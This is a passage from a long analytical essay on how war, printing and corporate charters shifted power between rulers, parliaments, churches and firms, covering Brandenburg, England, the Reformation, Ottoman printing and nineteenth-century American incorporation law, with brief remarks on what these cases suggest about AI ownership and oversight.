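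Two such rulers then face some chance of war. A war uses up the revenue both collect while it lasts, and the winner then takes the loser's revenue as well as his own. A richer ruler is more likely to win, but he is also a more tempting target. If money hardly affects who wins, the danger of losing everything outweighs the military advantage, and rulers centralise less than they would in peace.

The simplest version of the model gives each ruler's revenue as R = (1 − ¾θ) / (c − λθ), where θ is the chance of war, c is the cost of overcoming opposition at home, and λ is the effect of revenue on the chance of victory. Without the threat of war, revenue is 1/c. The threat raises revenue only if λ is more than ¾c, and c is higher in a country with powerful local lords. The following example assumes that the chance of war is even, that c is 10% higher in the divided state than in the cohesive one,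 and that the cohesive state's peacetime revenue is 100.

| Situation | Cohesive state's revenue | Divided state's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of war | 100 | 91 |
| Money matters little (λ = 0.5) | 83 | 74 |
| Money matters more (λ = 0.8) | 104 | 89 |
| Money matters a great deal (λ = 1.0) | 125 | 104 |

When λ is 0.8, the same threat leads the cohesive state to build more than it would in peace and the divided state to build less. The divided state gives up altogether, with its revenue falling as money becomes more important, only if it is also worse at turning money into military strength.

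Gennaioli and Voth compare these predictions with data on 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and a larger revenue advantage didn't improve its chances. After 1650 the richer side won consistently more often, and it was up to three times as likely to win as its opponent. Differences in population had no systematic effect.

Tax levels diverged widely between states. In 1500 the average person in England paid the equivalent of 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages in tax, and by 1780 they paid 15.5 days. In the Ottoman Empire the figure fell from 1.7 days to 1.5. Poland's total revenue fell from half of England's to about a twentieth. After 1650, tax pressure fell in a third of the fifty-year periods observed in divided states, compared with an eighth of those in cohesive states.

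The evidence from battles is weaker than it first appears. The regression for the years before 1650 uses only 38 battles, and the later estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect of money grew. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether correlations fit their theory, not trying to prove causation. The divergence in taxation is much harder to dispute, whatever caused it.

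In an extension of the model, lords have less reason to resist a ruler who can bind himself to leave them a share of the revenue he collects, and no reason if the share is large enough. A ruler who expects an expensive war might then want an institution, such as a parliament, that could hold him to that commitment. More expensive military force could therefore strengthen the bodies that check rulers as well as weaken them.

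### How a veto on taxes became dangerous

War had helped to create many of these assemblies. In *Window of Opportunity*, Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2023) studied 44 medieval monarchies and dated each parliament from the year when townsmen first joined a council that controlled taxes. No monarchy founded a parliament before it had self-governing towns. Among monarchies with such towns, one that averaged one conflict a year for 25 years was 5.6 percentage points more likely to found a parliament in any given year than one that never fought. If the peaceful monarchy had no chance of founding one, that difference would give the warlike monarchy about a 76% chance over the 25 years.

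Cox and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism, though they don't claim that these estimates prove causation. Medieval kings had no tax officials outside their own estates, so they relied on lords and towns to collect the money. A king who decreed a tax that a parliament had rejected had to ask the people who had just refused it to collect it. They could delay, and many had walls to protect them. China's emperors already had officials who collected taxes, so a war gave them no such reason to consult merchants.

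These parliaments controlled taxes but had no right to direct or audit the king's spending, so they were reluctant to grant him much. *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato 2025) argues that this deadlock was tolerable while war was cheap and became dangerous when victory depended on money. There were two ways out. The king could take away parliament's veto over taxes, or parliament could take control of spending.

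In 1500, all 101 territories studied, across nine monarchies, divided these powers between monarch and parliament. By 1789, more than half had become absolutist and 10% had given both powers to a parliament. The rest, mostly on the edges of their monarchies, still divided them. In a given year, an attempt to cut a parliament's power over taxes was 3.6 percentage points more likely if the territory's monarch had fought in every year of the previous decade than if the monarch hadn't fought in that decade.

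Absolutism was more common because a king could act alone and take on one territory at a time, while his opponents had to organise across many. The same difficulty lets the sovereign in Weingast's model rob one citizen while sparing another. No parliament in the study won control of spending before 1800 without a revolt or revolution in the background.

### Brandenburg's bargain of 1653

Frederick William of Brandenburg, the "Great Elector", inherited a poor country in 1640, during the Thirty Years War. (An elector was one of the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor.) In 1653 he made a deal, called the Recess, with the Brandenburg estates, who promised him a sum that historians usually put at 530,000 thalers over six and a half years.

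*The Brandenburg Recess*, from German History in Documents and Images, translates the main articles and shows what the estates received. Lords kept the right to hear their peasants' cases first. A peasant who sued his lord and lost would go to prison, so that others would "refrain from similar mischievous complaints". Serfdom remained wherever it was the custom, and a person who claimed to be free had to prove it, for which long residence as a free person was not enough. Nobles also kept various exemptions from duties on grain, wine and salt.

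The Elector promised the estates that he would make no important decision without their advice and no alliance affecting his subjects without their consent. The translation's editor calls this promise "a dead letter from the first". The estates shared the blame, because they had long since stopped trying to influence foreign policy except by objecting to war taxes.

The grant helped to pay for an army, though none of the translated articles mentions one. When war broke out between Sweden and Poland in 1655, the Elector deployed his troops and asked for more money. The estates refused to fund a war they thought didn't concern them, and he used his soldiers to collect the taxes anyway. The diet of 1653 was the last full one. By 1700 his successor had an army of 37,000 men.

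The estates had a commitment problem, and their own grant made it worse. The money ran out after a few years, but the army remained, and the Elector could use it to collect later taxes without their agreement. The nobles gave up a power they held collectively, but they also benefited, because each kept his privileges at home. The elite bargain survived in a new form, and much of the burden fell on peasants who had taken no part in it.

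The estates and their financial bodies kept considerable authority after the Recess, so the introduction in German History in Documents and Images rejects historians' older view of it as the founding charter of Prussian absolutism. Villagers also did better than the Recess's articles suggest. The war had left a severe shortage of labour, which improved their bargaining position, and the Electors refused to stop them from appealing to the princely courts against their lords.

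Cox and colleagues find that all but one of the absolutist monarchies in their study let regional assemblies or towns control some spending, one of the concessions they made to raise money for war. Brandenburg's estates likewise kept a role in running the country's finances, but they lost a power that mattered more for oversight, the ability to stop the Elector from taxing the country for a war they opposed.

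### England's army on a short lease

England came close to the same result. In 1685 Parliament granted James II the customs and excise for life, and growing trade made them worth much more than Parliament had expected. James used the money to build an army of about 40,000 men without Parliament's approval. Parliament had no force of its own that could remove him. He lost power in 1688 because William of Orange, the Dutch leader, invaded at the invitation of English opponents, and several of James's senior officers deserted him.

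The Bill of Rights of 1689 declared it illegal to raise taxes, or to keep an army in peacetime, without Parliament's consent. A declaration alone might have fared no better than the Elector's promise. Parliament backed it with the first Mutiny Act, which allowed military courts to punish mutiny and desertion but expired after several months. The government then had to ask for another, and annual renewal became the usual practice. This control was imperfect, since the Act lapsed for several years from 1698 and the army carried on without it.

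Money was the stronger control. Parliament refused to give William the customs revenue for life and increasingly granted money for named purposes. After peace came in 1697, Parliament cut the army in England to 7,000 men over two years and made him send home his Dutch guards. William was a successful general who badly wanted to keep the troops, but he couldn't pay them without Parliament.

Parliament also changed how the government borrowed. Earlier kings had forced subjects to lend, and in 1672 Charles II had suspended repayments. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that the settlement after 1688 made the Crown's promises credible, because a king could no longer rewrite the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, where people with wealth to lend had strong influence. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17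 million in 1697. Interest rates fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s. Parliament could not freely abuse its new power, since the Crown still proposed spending and the courts became more independent.

The slow fall in interest rates suggests that lenders needed decades of experience, and perhaps some years of peace, before they fully trusted the arrangement. But the political effect came sooner. A king who defied Parliament would now frighten the people who financed his wars. The English state became much better at taxing and fighting, while Parliament, which checked it, also became stronger. Few people could vote for Parliament, so this was a bargain among elites and still far from democracy.

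### Danger, money and the assemblies that survived

Downing (2020), in *The Military Revolution and Political Change*, first published in 1992, offers the best-known explanation of why countries took different political paths. He argues that medieval Western Europe's assemblies, local self-government and legal rights inclined it towards liberal democracy. Whether these survived depended on how a country paid for modern war. Where a ruler faced serious danger and had to extract men and money from his own people, he built a military bureaucracy and pushed the assemblies aside, as in Brandenburg and France.

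A country could escape this if it had natural defences, allies, foreign money or a rich commercial economy. The sea protected England, trade and credit helped pay for the Dutch army, and Swedish armies lived off German land for years. Poland avoided absolutism without modernising its army, and its neighbours eventually partitioned it.

Downing's account works well for Brandenburg but explains only part of what happened in England. The sea helps explain why English kings had so little excuse for a large army before 1688. But from 1689, England fought long, expensive wars against France and taxed its own people heavily to pay for them, and Parliament grew stronger. Sweden is also a weaker example than it looks, since its king gained absolute control of taxes and spending in 1680.

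The type of economy may explain some of this. Karaman and Pamuk (2013) find that, under the pressure of war, representative governments tended to build stronger states in commercial, urban economies, while authoritarian governments did so in rural ones. Because merchants could hide their goods or move them abroad, rulers who wanted commercial wealth needed their subjects' cooperation more than rulers who relied on land.

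### Did gunpowder drive any of this?

David Parrott's *The Business of War* challenges the idea that states grew steadily to meet the demands of war. According to Reviews in History, Parrott argues that private enterprise met much of the demand instead. The reviewer adds that the older story's rooms full of diligent bureaucrats never existed. Military contractors raised regiments on their own credit and expected to recover the cost from pay, plunder and occupied territory. The most famous contractor, Albrecht von Wallenstein, raised a huge army for the Holy Roman Emperor in the 1620s and became so powerful that the Emperor had him killed in 1634.

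Parrott's argument challenges the simple account in which firearms led to bureaucracy and then to absolutism, at least before the middle of the seventeenth century. A ruler could hire a modern army from contractors without first building a modern state. But the contractors still had to be paid, and the ruler now depended on them instead of on an assembly. The Great Elector's estates faced a different danger, a standing army that answered to the ruler.

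Another objection concerns dates. Latham (2018) finds the beginnings of a "war state" in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, when kings changed how they raised armies. France had a permanent land tax and a standing force by the 1440s, before the new fortresses and drilled infantry. The French had accepted the tax because the English occupied much of their country, and the king kept collecting it afterwards without calling the national assembly. The danger of war could therefore weaken an assembly before the military revolution made war much more expensive.

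Gunpowder seems to have added to existing strains on the arrangements between rulers and parliaments. It can't explain why those arrangements changed in different ways in Brandenburg and England, because both faced much the same weapons.

### Why the cost of force had opposite effects

Part of the answer may lie in who paid the taxes. English medieval kings were unusually strong, and the Oxford Centre for Intellectual History's *Power over the most Powerful* estimates that they raised three to four times as much per head as French kings between 1200 and 1498. They could tax their nobles, as *Medieval Institutions* points out, while the nobility of absolutist France was exempt. This explanation traces Parliament's strength to powerful kings, rather than to weak ones as the usual story does. Nobles who pay a tax have a reason to care how the king spends it, while exempt nobles can agree to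 a tax, or stop resisting one, at other people's expense. Brandenburg's estates had used much of their bargaining power in 1653 to protect such privileges.

Timing mattered as much, because the Elector needed his estates only until he had an army, whereas William III needed Parliament every time he had to pay for one. The English arrangement also gave lenders, taxpayers and members of Parliament a common interest in keeping it, which made them harder to divide. It still depended on luck. If James's officers had stayed loyal in 1688, historians might now describe his life grant as England's version of the Recess.

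Assemblies could also keep too much power. Reforms failed in Poland's Sejm, the assembly of nobles, because its rules required unanimity. The nobles kept their veto throughout the military revolution but never used their power to fund an army that could defend the country. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria took all of Poland's territory, and the Sejm disappeared along with the state.

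## Printing in England, Germany and the Ottoman Empire

A printing press was cheap enough for a journeyman to set up in a back room, whereas gunpowder favoured whoever could pay for fortresses and fleets. Printing therefore spread to people whom no ruler had chosen, and governments had few officials to watch them. In England the Crown, and later Parliament, relied on leading members of the book trade to police the rest, and rewarded them with a monopoly. The arrangement lasted, with interruptions, from 1557 to 1695, so it is a long test of what happens when a state oversees a technology by sharing the monopoly profits.

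### A monopoly in return for policing

London's bookbinders, booksellers and text writers had belonged to a guild since 1403. In 1557 Queen Mary gave it a royal charter as the Stationers' Company. After that, only Company members and holders of a royal licence could print for sale in England. The charter covered 97 freemen, according to *World book heritage 39a press control* (2020), and let the Company's officials imprison offenders for up to three months without trial. They could also search any printer's or bookseller's premises "as often as they please", in the wording Allen reproduces in *The History and Antiquities of London, Westminster, Southwark, and Parts Adjacent*.

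The Company then made its own rules, under which a member who entered a book in its register gained the sole right to print that book, with no time limit. Authors couldn't hold this right because they weren't members.

*Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (Deazley, 2008) gives several reasons to doubt that Mary's charter was a simple exchange in which the printers got a monopoly and the queen got censors. Many historians have read it that way, and the charter does begin by condemning "seditious and heretical books". The Stationers' Company still explains it as an attempt to control a subversive new technology. But the Company had already asked for a charter in 1542, so it evidently wanted one for its own purposes. Mary's Protestant successor, Elizabeth, confirmed the charter almost word for word, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine. Of the 1,600 entries in the register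 between 1557 and 1571, only about fifty record an official licence. Elizabeth's government censored mainly through treason laws and royal proclamations against particular books.

The exchange became more substantial over time. Church officials approved 3% of the books registered in the 1560s and 42% of those registered in the 1580s. In 1586 the leading stationers began to present their commercial demands as a way to suppress dangerous religious writing. By 1637 the rules for the whole trade rested on a decree of Star Chamber, a court that the king's councillors dominated.

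### Parliament takes over the bargain

In July 1641 a Parliament at odds with Charles I abolished Star Chamber, and the decree lapsed with it. Journeymen opened their own shops, and pirates reprinted the Company's books. Fewer members used the register, since no court would now enforce it. The first newsbook of the period, a report of parliamentary proceedings, appeared that November, and Gale notes that it had several competitors within weeks.

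Parliament had meant to end the king's control of the press, but it wanted some control of its own. The First Amendment Encyclopedia lists orders that Parliament sent to the Stationers in July 1641, January 1642 and March 1643. In the last, Parliament told them to seize "scandalous and lying Pamphlets", but the orders had little effect.

In April 1643 the Company offered Parliament terms, which Deazley's *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (2008) sets out. The stationers argued that nobody else could police the presses so well. But they warned that too much competition would make stationers poor and lead them to break the law, as cattle break out of an overgrazed field. They therefore wanted limits on apprentices and printing houses, and legal recognition of their property in books. They denied that this would be a harmful monopoly, arguing that books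 were not necessities like food and clothing.

Parliament accepted most of this in June. Under *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*, on British History Online, a licenser appointed by Parliament had to approve each book, and the Company had to register it. Nobody could print a registered book without the owner's consent. The Company's officers could break down doors, arrest authors and carry illegal presses to their hall to destroy them. Parliament also complained in the ordinance that some printers had taken revenge on the Company's agents by pirating their most profitable books.

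The new arrangement gave Parliament a power that had belonged to the king, and the leading stationers recovered their rents at the expense of journeymen and outsiders. The Company also did some of the censoring itself, as its clerk was responsible for licensing small pamphlets, according to the list of licensers on British History Online. Illegal printing continued, and Parliament kept issuing new orders against it. In 1655, Oliver Cromwell, who by then ruled England, finally reduced the number of licensed newsbooks to two.

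### Why the Commons let licensing lapse

After the monarchy returned in 1660, a group of printers who resented the booksellers' control of the Company asked Charles II for a company of their own. They said this was the only way to prevent seditious printing. By then, the book trade usually sought privileges by offering to censor.

Charles kept the old Company but trusted it less. Under the Licensing Act of 1662, royal messengers shared the work of searching for illegal presses, and a royal official, the Surveyor of the Press, took over much of the responsibility for suppressing unlicensed books. Roger L'Estrange, who became Surveyor in 1663, thought that the printers and booksellers who were supposed to enforce the rules were undermining them. The Company had good reason to hunt for pirated books, which cost its members money, but less reason to hunt for seditious pamphlets, which sold well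 and might have been printed by one of its own members. The state relied on the Company to suppress both and couldn't easily check its work.

Parliament first passed the Act for two years, renewed it until 1679, let it lapse, and revived it in 1685. In February 1695 the Commons declined to renew it again. The Lords tried to restore it, and the Commons sent them a list of objections.

Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) traces many of these objections to the philosopher John Locke, whose friend Edward Clarke was the member who reported them to the Commons. Locke did mention the liberty to print, but directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers", whose monopoly of the Latin classics had produced bad and expensive editions. The Commons likewise objected mainly to the restraint of trade, but added that the Act had failed in its purpose and that the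 ordinary courts could punish seditious authors without it.

England thus abandoned censorship before publication largely because influential people disliked a monopoly. This fits North, Wallis and Weingast's claim that elites usually open up a privilege when it suits them. The law's expiry date also helped, because opponents only needed the Commons to refuse renewal, rather than a majority in both houses for repeal. The Mutiny Act, which also expired unless renewed, gave Parliament similar control over the army.

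Authors still risked prosecution for what they published, but they no longer needed permission first. The Company lobbied for new protection, and in 1710 Parliament passed the Statute of Anne, which protected copyright without licensing content. Some of the old rents lasted much longer, including the Company's sole right to print almanacs, which it kept until the bookseller Thomas Carnan defeated it in court during the reign of George III.

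### Did print cause the English Civil War?

Samuel Hammond uses the English Civil War as his main historical warning about AI. In the first of his essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, he grants that the war's immediate causes were complex but calls disruptive technology the "macro story". He argues that cheap printing let religious dissenters find one another and organise against the Church while Parliament was challenging the Crown. He thinks AI could either give the state total control or break it up, and fears results at least as destabilising as that war.

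The last step of this argument has a problem with its dates. Hammond writes that controls on the press all but collapsed in 1643 and left an unregulated market, but the fighting had already begun in August 1642. The controls actually collapsed in July 1641, and Parliament restored them in 1643.

Moving the date to 1641 helps Hammond's argument in one respect, because it puts the unregulated presses before the war. The newsbooks had about nine months to harden opinion on both sides. But the presses were free only because Parliament had abolished the king's court, and Parliament was sitting only because Charles I had needed money to fight a rebellion in Scotland. The quarrel among England's rulers came first and ended control of the press.

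This test does not rule out a more gradual effect. Decades of printed Bibles and sermons may well have spread the religious disagreements over which people later fought. That can't explain why war came in 1642 rather than twenty years earlier or later, but it could have made the quarrel harder to settle. Charles II took a view close to Hammond's when he told the Commons that the liberty of the press had been a great occasion of the rebellion. But he was asking them for a censorship law at the time, and blaming the press was convenient for a king whose father had lost the war.

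England's experience therefore supports a narrower warning than Hammond's. Unlicensed printing had continued for decades without bringing down the government, and licensing collapsed when the people in charge of it turned on each other.

### Presses and Protestant cities in Germany

Germany offers better evidence that printing itself changed the balance of power. Johannes Gutenberg built Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and Martin Luther began his attack on Church abuses in Wittenberg, some 250 miles away, in 1517. Over the next three years Luther's publications sold more than 300,000 copies. Reformers wrote pamphlets of about eight pages, which were easy to hide and to read aloud to people who couldn't read. Because transport was expensive and copyright didn't exist, pamphlets usually reached new regions when local printers copied them, so people in cities with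 a press heard more of the reformers' arguments.

*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) tested whether this made a difference. The data cover Central and Western European cities with a known population by 1500, and record whether each had a press by that year and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In a simple comparison, cities with presses were less likely to become Protestant, apparently because presses went to large cities, which were less likely to convert. Rubin therefore controlled for population, universities, bishops, trade links, political independence, and distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where another reformer worked.

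Even then, something unmeasured, most obviously literacy before printing, might explain both the presses and the religion. To address this, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz. The first printers were Gutenberg's apprentices and business partners, who kept secret the mixture of metals needed to cast type, so printing spread outward from Mainz. If distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only by making a press more or less likely, it isolates the effect of the press.

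| Year | Press cities' extra chance of being Protestant, with controls only | The same, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No statistically significant difference | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9.4 percentage points | 43.6 percentage points |
| 1600 | 11.0 percentage points | 28.7 percentage points |

Rubin attributes the gap between the columns to the Church's role as one of the printers' biggest early customers. He argues that presses often went to cities where the Church was strong, which hid much of their effect. That is plausible, but the correction is very large, and every figure in the last column depends on the assumption about Mainz. Another estimation method gave weaker results, and its figure for 1600 was slightly negative, though not significantly so. The published version, Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014), still puts the effect in 1600 at 29 percentage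 points or more.

The direction of the effect is easier to accept than its size. By 1530, 70% of the leading German-speaking printing centres of the 1470s were Protestant, compared with about a third of German-speaking cities overall. But Cologne, one of the largest, stayed Catholic. The German case may also be unusual. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, agree that print was crucial in Luther's Germany but warn against assuming that it played the same part elsewhere.

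### How German princes gained from the Church's loss

Before Luther, the Catholic Church was the only body in Western Europe that could give a ruler religious approval, and it demanded a great deal of land, tax exemptions and political power in return. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) treats the Reformation as the arrival of a competitor. Protestant theologians needed princes to protect them, so they asked for less than the Church did. Catholic princes could bargain harder too, because they now had an alternative.

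The theologians at first set the condition that the wealth of closed monasteries pay for pastors, schools and poor relief, with princes keeping only what was left. The rulers of Pomerania and Württemberg rejected a draft agreement on these terms. In Hesse about 40% of monastic wealth went to the ruler, and a count of East Frisia turned one monastery into his summer residence. Cantoni and colleagues find that lords enriched themselves substantially in 16 of the 18 Protestant territories they studied.

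They also counted how many of 3,094 monasteries remained open within 25 kilometres of each of more than 2,200 German towns. The average number near towns with Protestant lords had fallen by more than two-thirds by 1600. It fell much less around Catholic towns, although the two groups had followed similar trends before 1517.

University graduates, like the wealth, moved away from the Church. The study compares graduates of universities that became Protestant with those of universities that stayed Catholic, before and after the Reformation. Before it, about 57% took a first job in the Church. Afterwards, that share fell by 11 to 13 percentage points more among graduates of the Protestant universities. The share of degrees in theology, about 6% beforehand, fell by 4.5 points more. The share of graduates taking administrative jobs seems to have grown by about 5 points from a base of 10%, but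 this could be chance. Career records exist for only about a third of the graduates, so the figures for jobs are less reliable than those for degrees. New construction also shifted from churches to palaces and administrative offices.

The Church tried to recover its property through the *Reichskammergericht*, the highest court of the Holy Roman Empire. After a purge removed Protestant judges from the court, the Protestant princes formed a military alliance in 1530, partly to keep what they had taken. The threat of a ruling could delay the princes while the court functioned. The Elector of Saxony, for example, waited until the 1540s, when the court had stopped sitting, before he placed confiscated property under his own officials. But the court had no means of enforcing a judgment against so many princes at once, and the settlement after a war between the emperor and the alliance in effect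 legalised the earlier seizures.

Cantoni and colleagues measure the effects of the Reformation, not of printing, so the link from printing to princely wealth depends on Rubin's evidence. If that evidence holds, printing helped to concentrate power even though it was spread among hundreds of small printers and nobody controlled it. It did so by weakening the Church, the only institution that had been able to bargain with princes as an equal. The Church had acted in its own interest, but for many subjects it was the only check on princes. Territorial governments took over its courts and much of its land, and their officials became more intrusive in towns and villages.

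### Ottoman sultans and their religious scholars

Ottoman rulers quickly adopted new weapons but took almost three centuries to permit printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic characters. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012), in *The political economy of mass printing*, explain the difference by whom each technology would have hurt. Sultans could keep more revenue because religious authorities gave them legitimacy. Unlike cannon, mass printing would have weakened those authorities, so it threatened the sultan's income even if it made the empire more productive.

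Their more general model, in *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2011), also predicts that a ruler will relent when another source of legitimacy appears that the technology doesn't harm. They argue that this happened in the Ottoman Empire in the eighteenth century. The ruler in this model blocks an innovation to protect an ally, rather than to protect himself as in Acemoglu and Robinson's. European princes had less reason to protect the Church. They still paid heavily for its approval in 1517, but by this account their dependence on it had been declining since well before Gutenberg.

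The Ottoman sultans may never have banned printing. The historian Kathryn Schwartz makes this case in an essay whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023). Schwartz traces the belief in a ban to a few early modern European accounts, on which later Western and Arabic historians relied too heavily, and contrasts it with the surviving Ottoman documents. Schwartz also objects to asking why the Ottomans took so long to adopt printing, because the question treats Europe's experience as the norm.

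Two Jewish brothers set up a press in Ottoman Constantinople in the late 1400s, according to Khabar Keslan's *Pluralism's Imprint*. When Sultan Ahmed III approved the first official press in the eighteenth century, he limited it to secular works and left the Quran and other religious texts to the copyists. The legitimacy theory would predict this restriction. But the copyists also had reason to want it, because they made their living from religious texts, and the sultan might have imposed it simply to avoid a fight with an organised trade.

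Later evidence is mixed too. *The Ottoman printing enterprise*, a thesis covering 1831 to 1863, finds that traditional and religious titles greatly outnumbered new ones. This might suggest that religious scholars had little to fear from the press, although the books that did the Church most harm in Germany were also religious.

If Schwartz is right, the policy that Coşgel and colleagues explain well may not have existed for most of the period. Low demand for printed books, or loyalty to manuscripts, could explain the delay without any decision by a sultan. Their theory is more reliable as an explanation of Ahmed's restriction than of the centuries before it.

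### Cheaper persuasion for those who govern

Rulers in all these cases worried about what other people would print. AI could also make it cheaper for rulers to persuade people themselves. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a governing elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change people's minds. The elite doesn't know which policy it will want next year. Small shifts in opinion cost little, but the cost rises steeply for larger ones.

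Suppose an elite values getting its way on a policy at 1, and changing the minds of a share *x* of the public costs it 25*x*². If 80% of people support one policy and the elite later wants the opposite, it must win over 30% of the public. That costs 2.25, more than the policy is worth, so the elite gives up. If opinion is evenly split, the elite can get either policy at almost no cost. An elite without rivals therefore gains from a divided public even when most people currently agree with it. In the model, such an elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and it moves opinion towards one faster when persuasion is cheaper.

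Competition between elites can reverse this. If two opposed elites take turns in power, an evenly split public is easy for the next government to win over, so the current one may prefer to build a majority too large for its rival to overturn. If moving a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*², the rival would move at most 20%, so a majority of 70% is safe. If the cost falls to 10*x*², a safe majority has to reach about 82%. Below 4*x*², even unanimous support can be overturned. In Kunievsky's simulations of a longer contest, rivals may likewise keep the public united when persuasion is expensive, but they divide it when persuasion is very cheap.

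This model is purely theoretical, and it defines polarisation narrowly, as how evenly opinion divides, regardless of how much the two sides hate each other. More importantly, only the elite in power can change people's minds in the model, which has no independent newspapers or dissenters printing in secret. In seventeenth-century England, where pamphleteers answered the government within days, the elite could not have steered opinion so easily.

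AI could come closer to the model's assumption because a few companies own the most capable systems. The Stationers had to search houses to find illegal presses, and some of their own members were working against them. A company that runs an AI system in its own data centres doesn't need to search, because it can record what people ask for and control the answers. If a government offered such a company protection from competitors in return for control over what the system tells people, the company could deliver that control.

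Models that people can download and run on their own computers are more like scattered presses. Hammond considers open-source AI an essential check on monopoly by the state or a few large firms, though he also fears that it could spread dangerous abilities faster than defences against them. Central ownership helps democratic oversight in one way, because a regulator can inspect a handful of companies more easily than L'Estrange could inspect the back rooms of London. The same concentration would also help a government that wanted to censor, so it matters who can take the regulator's powers away. In 1695 the House of Commons could end the censors' powers simply by refusing to renew them.

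## Company charters, railways and the first American regulators

England's House of Commons ended press licensing largely because it disliked the Stationers' monopoly. American states later made a similar change on a much larger scale when they stopped granting company charters as political favours and let anyone who met fixed conditions form a company. Some firms that grew under the new rules, especially the railways, became rich enough to buy judges and legislators. In 1887 Congress responded by creating its first regulatory agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission.

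### Charters as political favours

In the early United States, people who wanted to form a corporation usually needed the state legislature to pass an act naming them. Such "special" laws, written for particular people or places, made up most state legislation. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2020), in *Economic Crisis, General Laws, and the Mid-19th-Century Transformation of American Political Economy*, count 550 acts in Indiana in a single year. About half benefited particular local governments, and nearly 40% benefited named individuals or organisations.

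A charter was worth more if few people could get one. Wallis describes in *Constitutions, Corporations, and Corruption* how New Jersey gave the Camden and Amboy railway a monopoly of the route between New York and Philadelphia in return for a block of its stock. New York's ruling faction gave bank charters only to its allies. Taxpayers also shared in these rents. By the 1830s Massachusetts raised more than half its revenue from a tax on bank capital, and Alabama and Georgia had replaced their property taxes with dividends from state-owned banks.

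Politicians out of office called the charter system corrupt, then ran it the same way once they won, because a faction with no charters to hand out would lose its supporters. Nearly all white men could vote by the 1820s, and closer elections made favours more valuable. So for about fifty years competitive elections gave politicians more reason to restrict entry to the economy, although the theory of open access predicts that political and economic competition will support each other.

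### Why legislators gave up a source of rents

The system broke down over canals. A canal raises the value of land near it, and voters elsewhere don't want to pay for it. States avoided this problem with what Wallis calls "taxless finance". They borrowed the money, or traded privileges for it, and told voters that the project would pay for itself, so taxpayers would owe money only if it failed. State debts grew from a few million dollars in 1820 to about $200 million in 1841. Indiana authorised $10 million of bonds when its annual budget was $50,000. A depression began in 1839. *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation* (Wallis, Sylla and Grinath, 2004) records that eight states and the Territory of Florida defaulted in 1841 and 1842.

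Twelve states wrote new constitutions over the next decade. Eleven of them required general incorporation laws, which let people form a company without asking the legislature, and also made the state raise taxes before it borrowed. Wallis explains that the two reforms came together because states had used special charters to pay for projects without taxes, so they had to restrict charters as well as debt.

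Indiana's canal bill had won support from nearly every region, which made it hard for either party to blame the other, so the delegates who met in 1850 to write a new constitution blamed the rules. One of them, a judge named Kilgore, joked that the other surviving legislators who had voted for the bill seemed to have lost their memories. The 1851 constitution banned special charters and required general laws wherever possible. General bills made up 8% of the bills Indiana passed in 1850 and 65% in 1855, according to Mendenhall and Hall.

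When Pennsylvania followed in the 1870s, its party leaders had a less public-spirited motive: they wanted more control over their own legislators. By one contemporary count, the legislature passed 81 general laws and 1,274 special ones in 1868. Local bosses controlled these favours, and legislators seldom objected to one another's bills, so the Republican leaders who ran the state had little hold over their own members. When the leaders wanted a stricter voter registration law, the party's Philadelphia faction delayed the bill until the faction got control of the city's voter rolls.

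Lamoreaux and Wallis (2025) argue in *General Laws and the Emergence of Durable Political Parties* that these leaders called a constitutional convention to end special laws because such laws kept the factions alive. This weakened the factions, since local bosses lost their main source of favours while Simon Cameron, the state's Republican senator, still had federal jobs to distribute. His party dominated Pennsylvania for decades. This fits the claim that elites open access when it suits them, although the rents that Cameron's party gave up had belonged mostly to his rivals.

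The change was also less sudden than the story of the debt crisis suggests. Hilt, in *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access*, traces general laws for manufacturers back to New York in 1811. That law limited a company's capital to $100,000 and its life to 20 years. New Jersey, Ohio and Illinois copied it and later repealed their versions. Several Southern states excluded people who weren't white, while states without a general law often granted special charters freely. The date of a state's first general law is therefore weak evidence of who could form a company there. Lamoreaux and Wallis add that even in states with general laws, people with political connections could get better terms by special charter until the state's constitution banned the practice.

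When each company had its own political deal, a state could do little to control it, whatever restrictions its charter contained. General laws made regulation easier by letting a legislature set terms for a whole industry. Pennsylvania's new constitution, for example, forbade railways to give rebates to favoured customers, merge with competing lines or go into mining. Businesses adapted by lobbying together over general laws instead of each seeking its own bill.

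### Firms too large for the courts

Wallis (2008) explains in *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests* that free entry weakens political privilege because new firms compete the rents away, leaving politicians with little to trade. Free entry worked less well for railways, because a second line between two towns costs about as much to build as the first, and many towns didn't have enough traffic for both. Farmers with only one line to market therefore gained little from the right to start a railway company.

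Firms of every kind were also growing. In 1832, an incomplete survey found 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000. By 1917, 278 firms had assets above $20 million. Charles Eliot, the president of Harvard, noted in 1888 that one modest Boston railway had three times as many employees as the state of Massachusetts.

People harmed by these firms had to go to court, where money regularly decided the outcome, according to *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001). When Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought over the Erie railway, each acquired judges who issued injunctions on request. Gould won by paying larger bribes to more New York legislators. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing.

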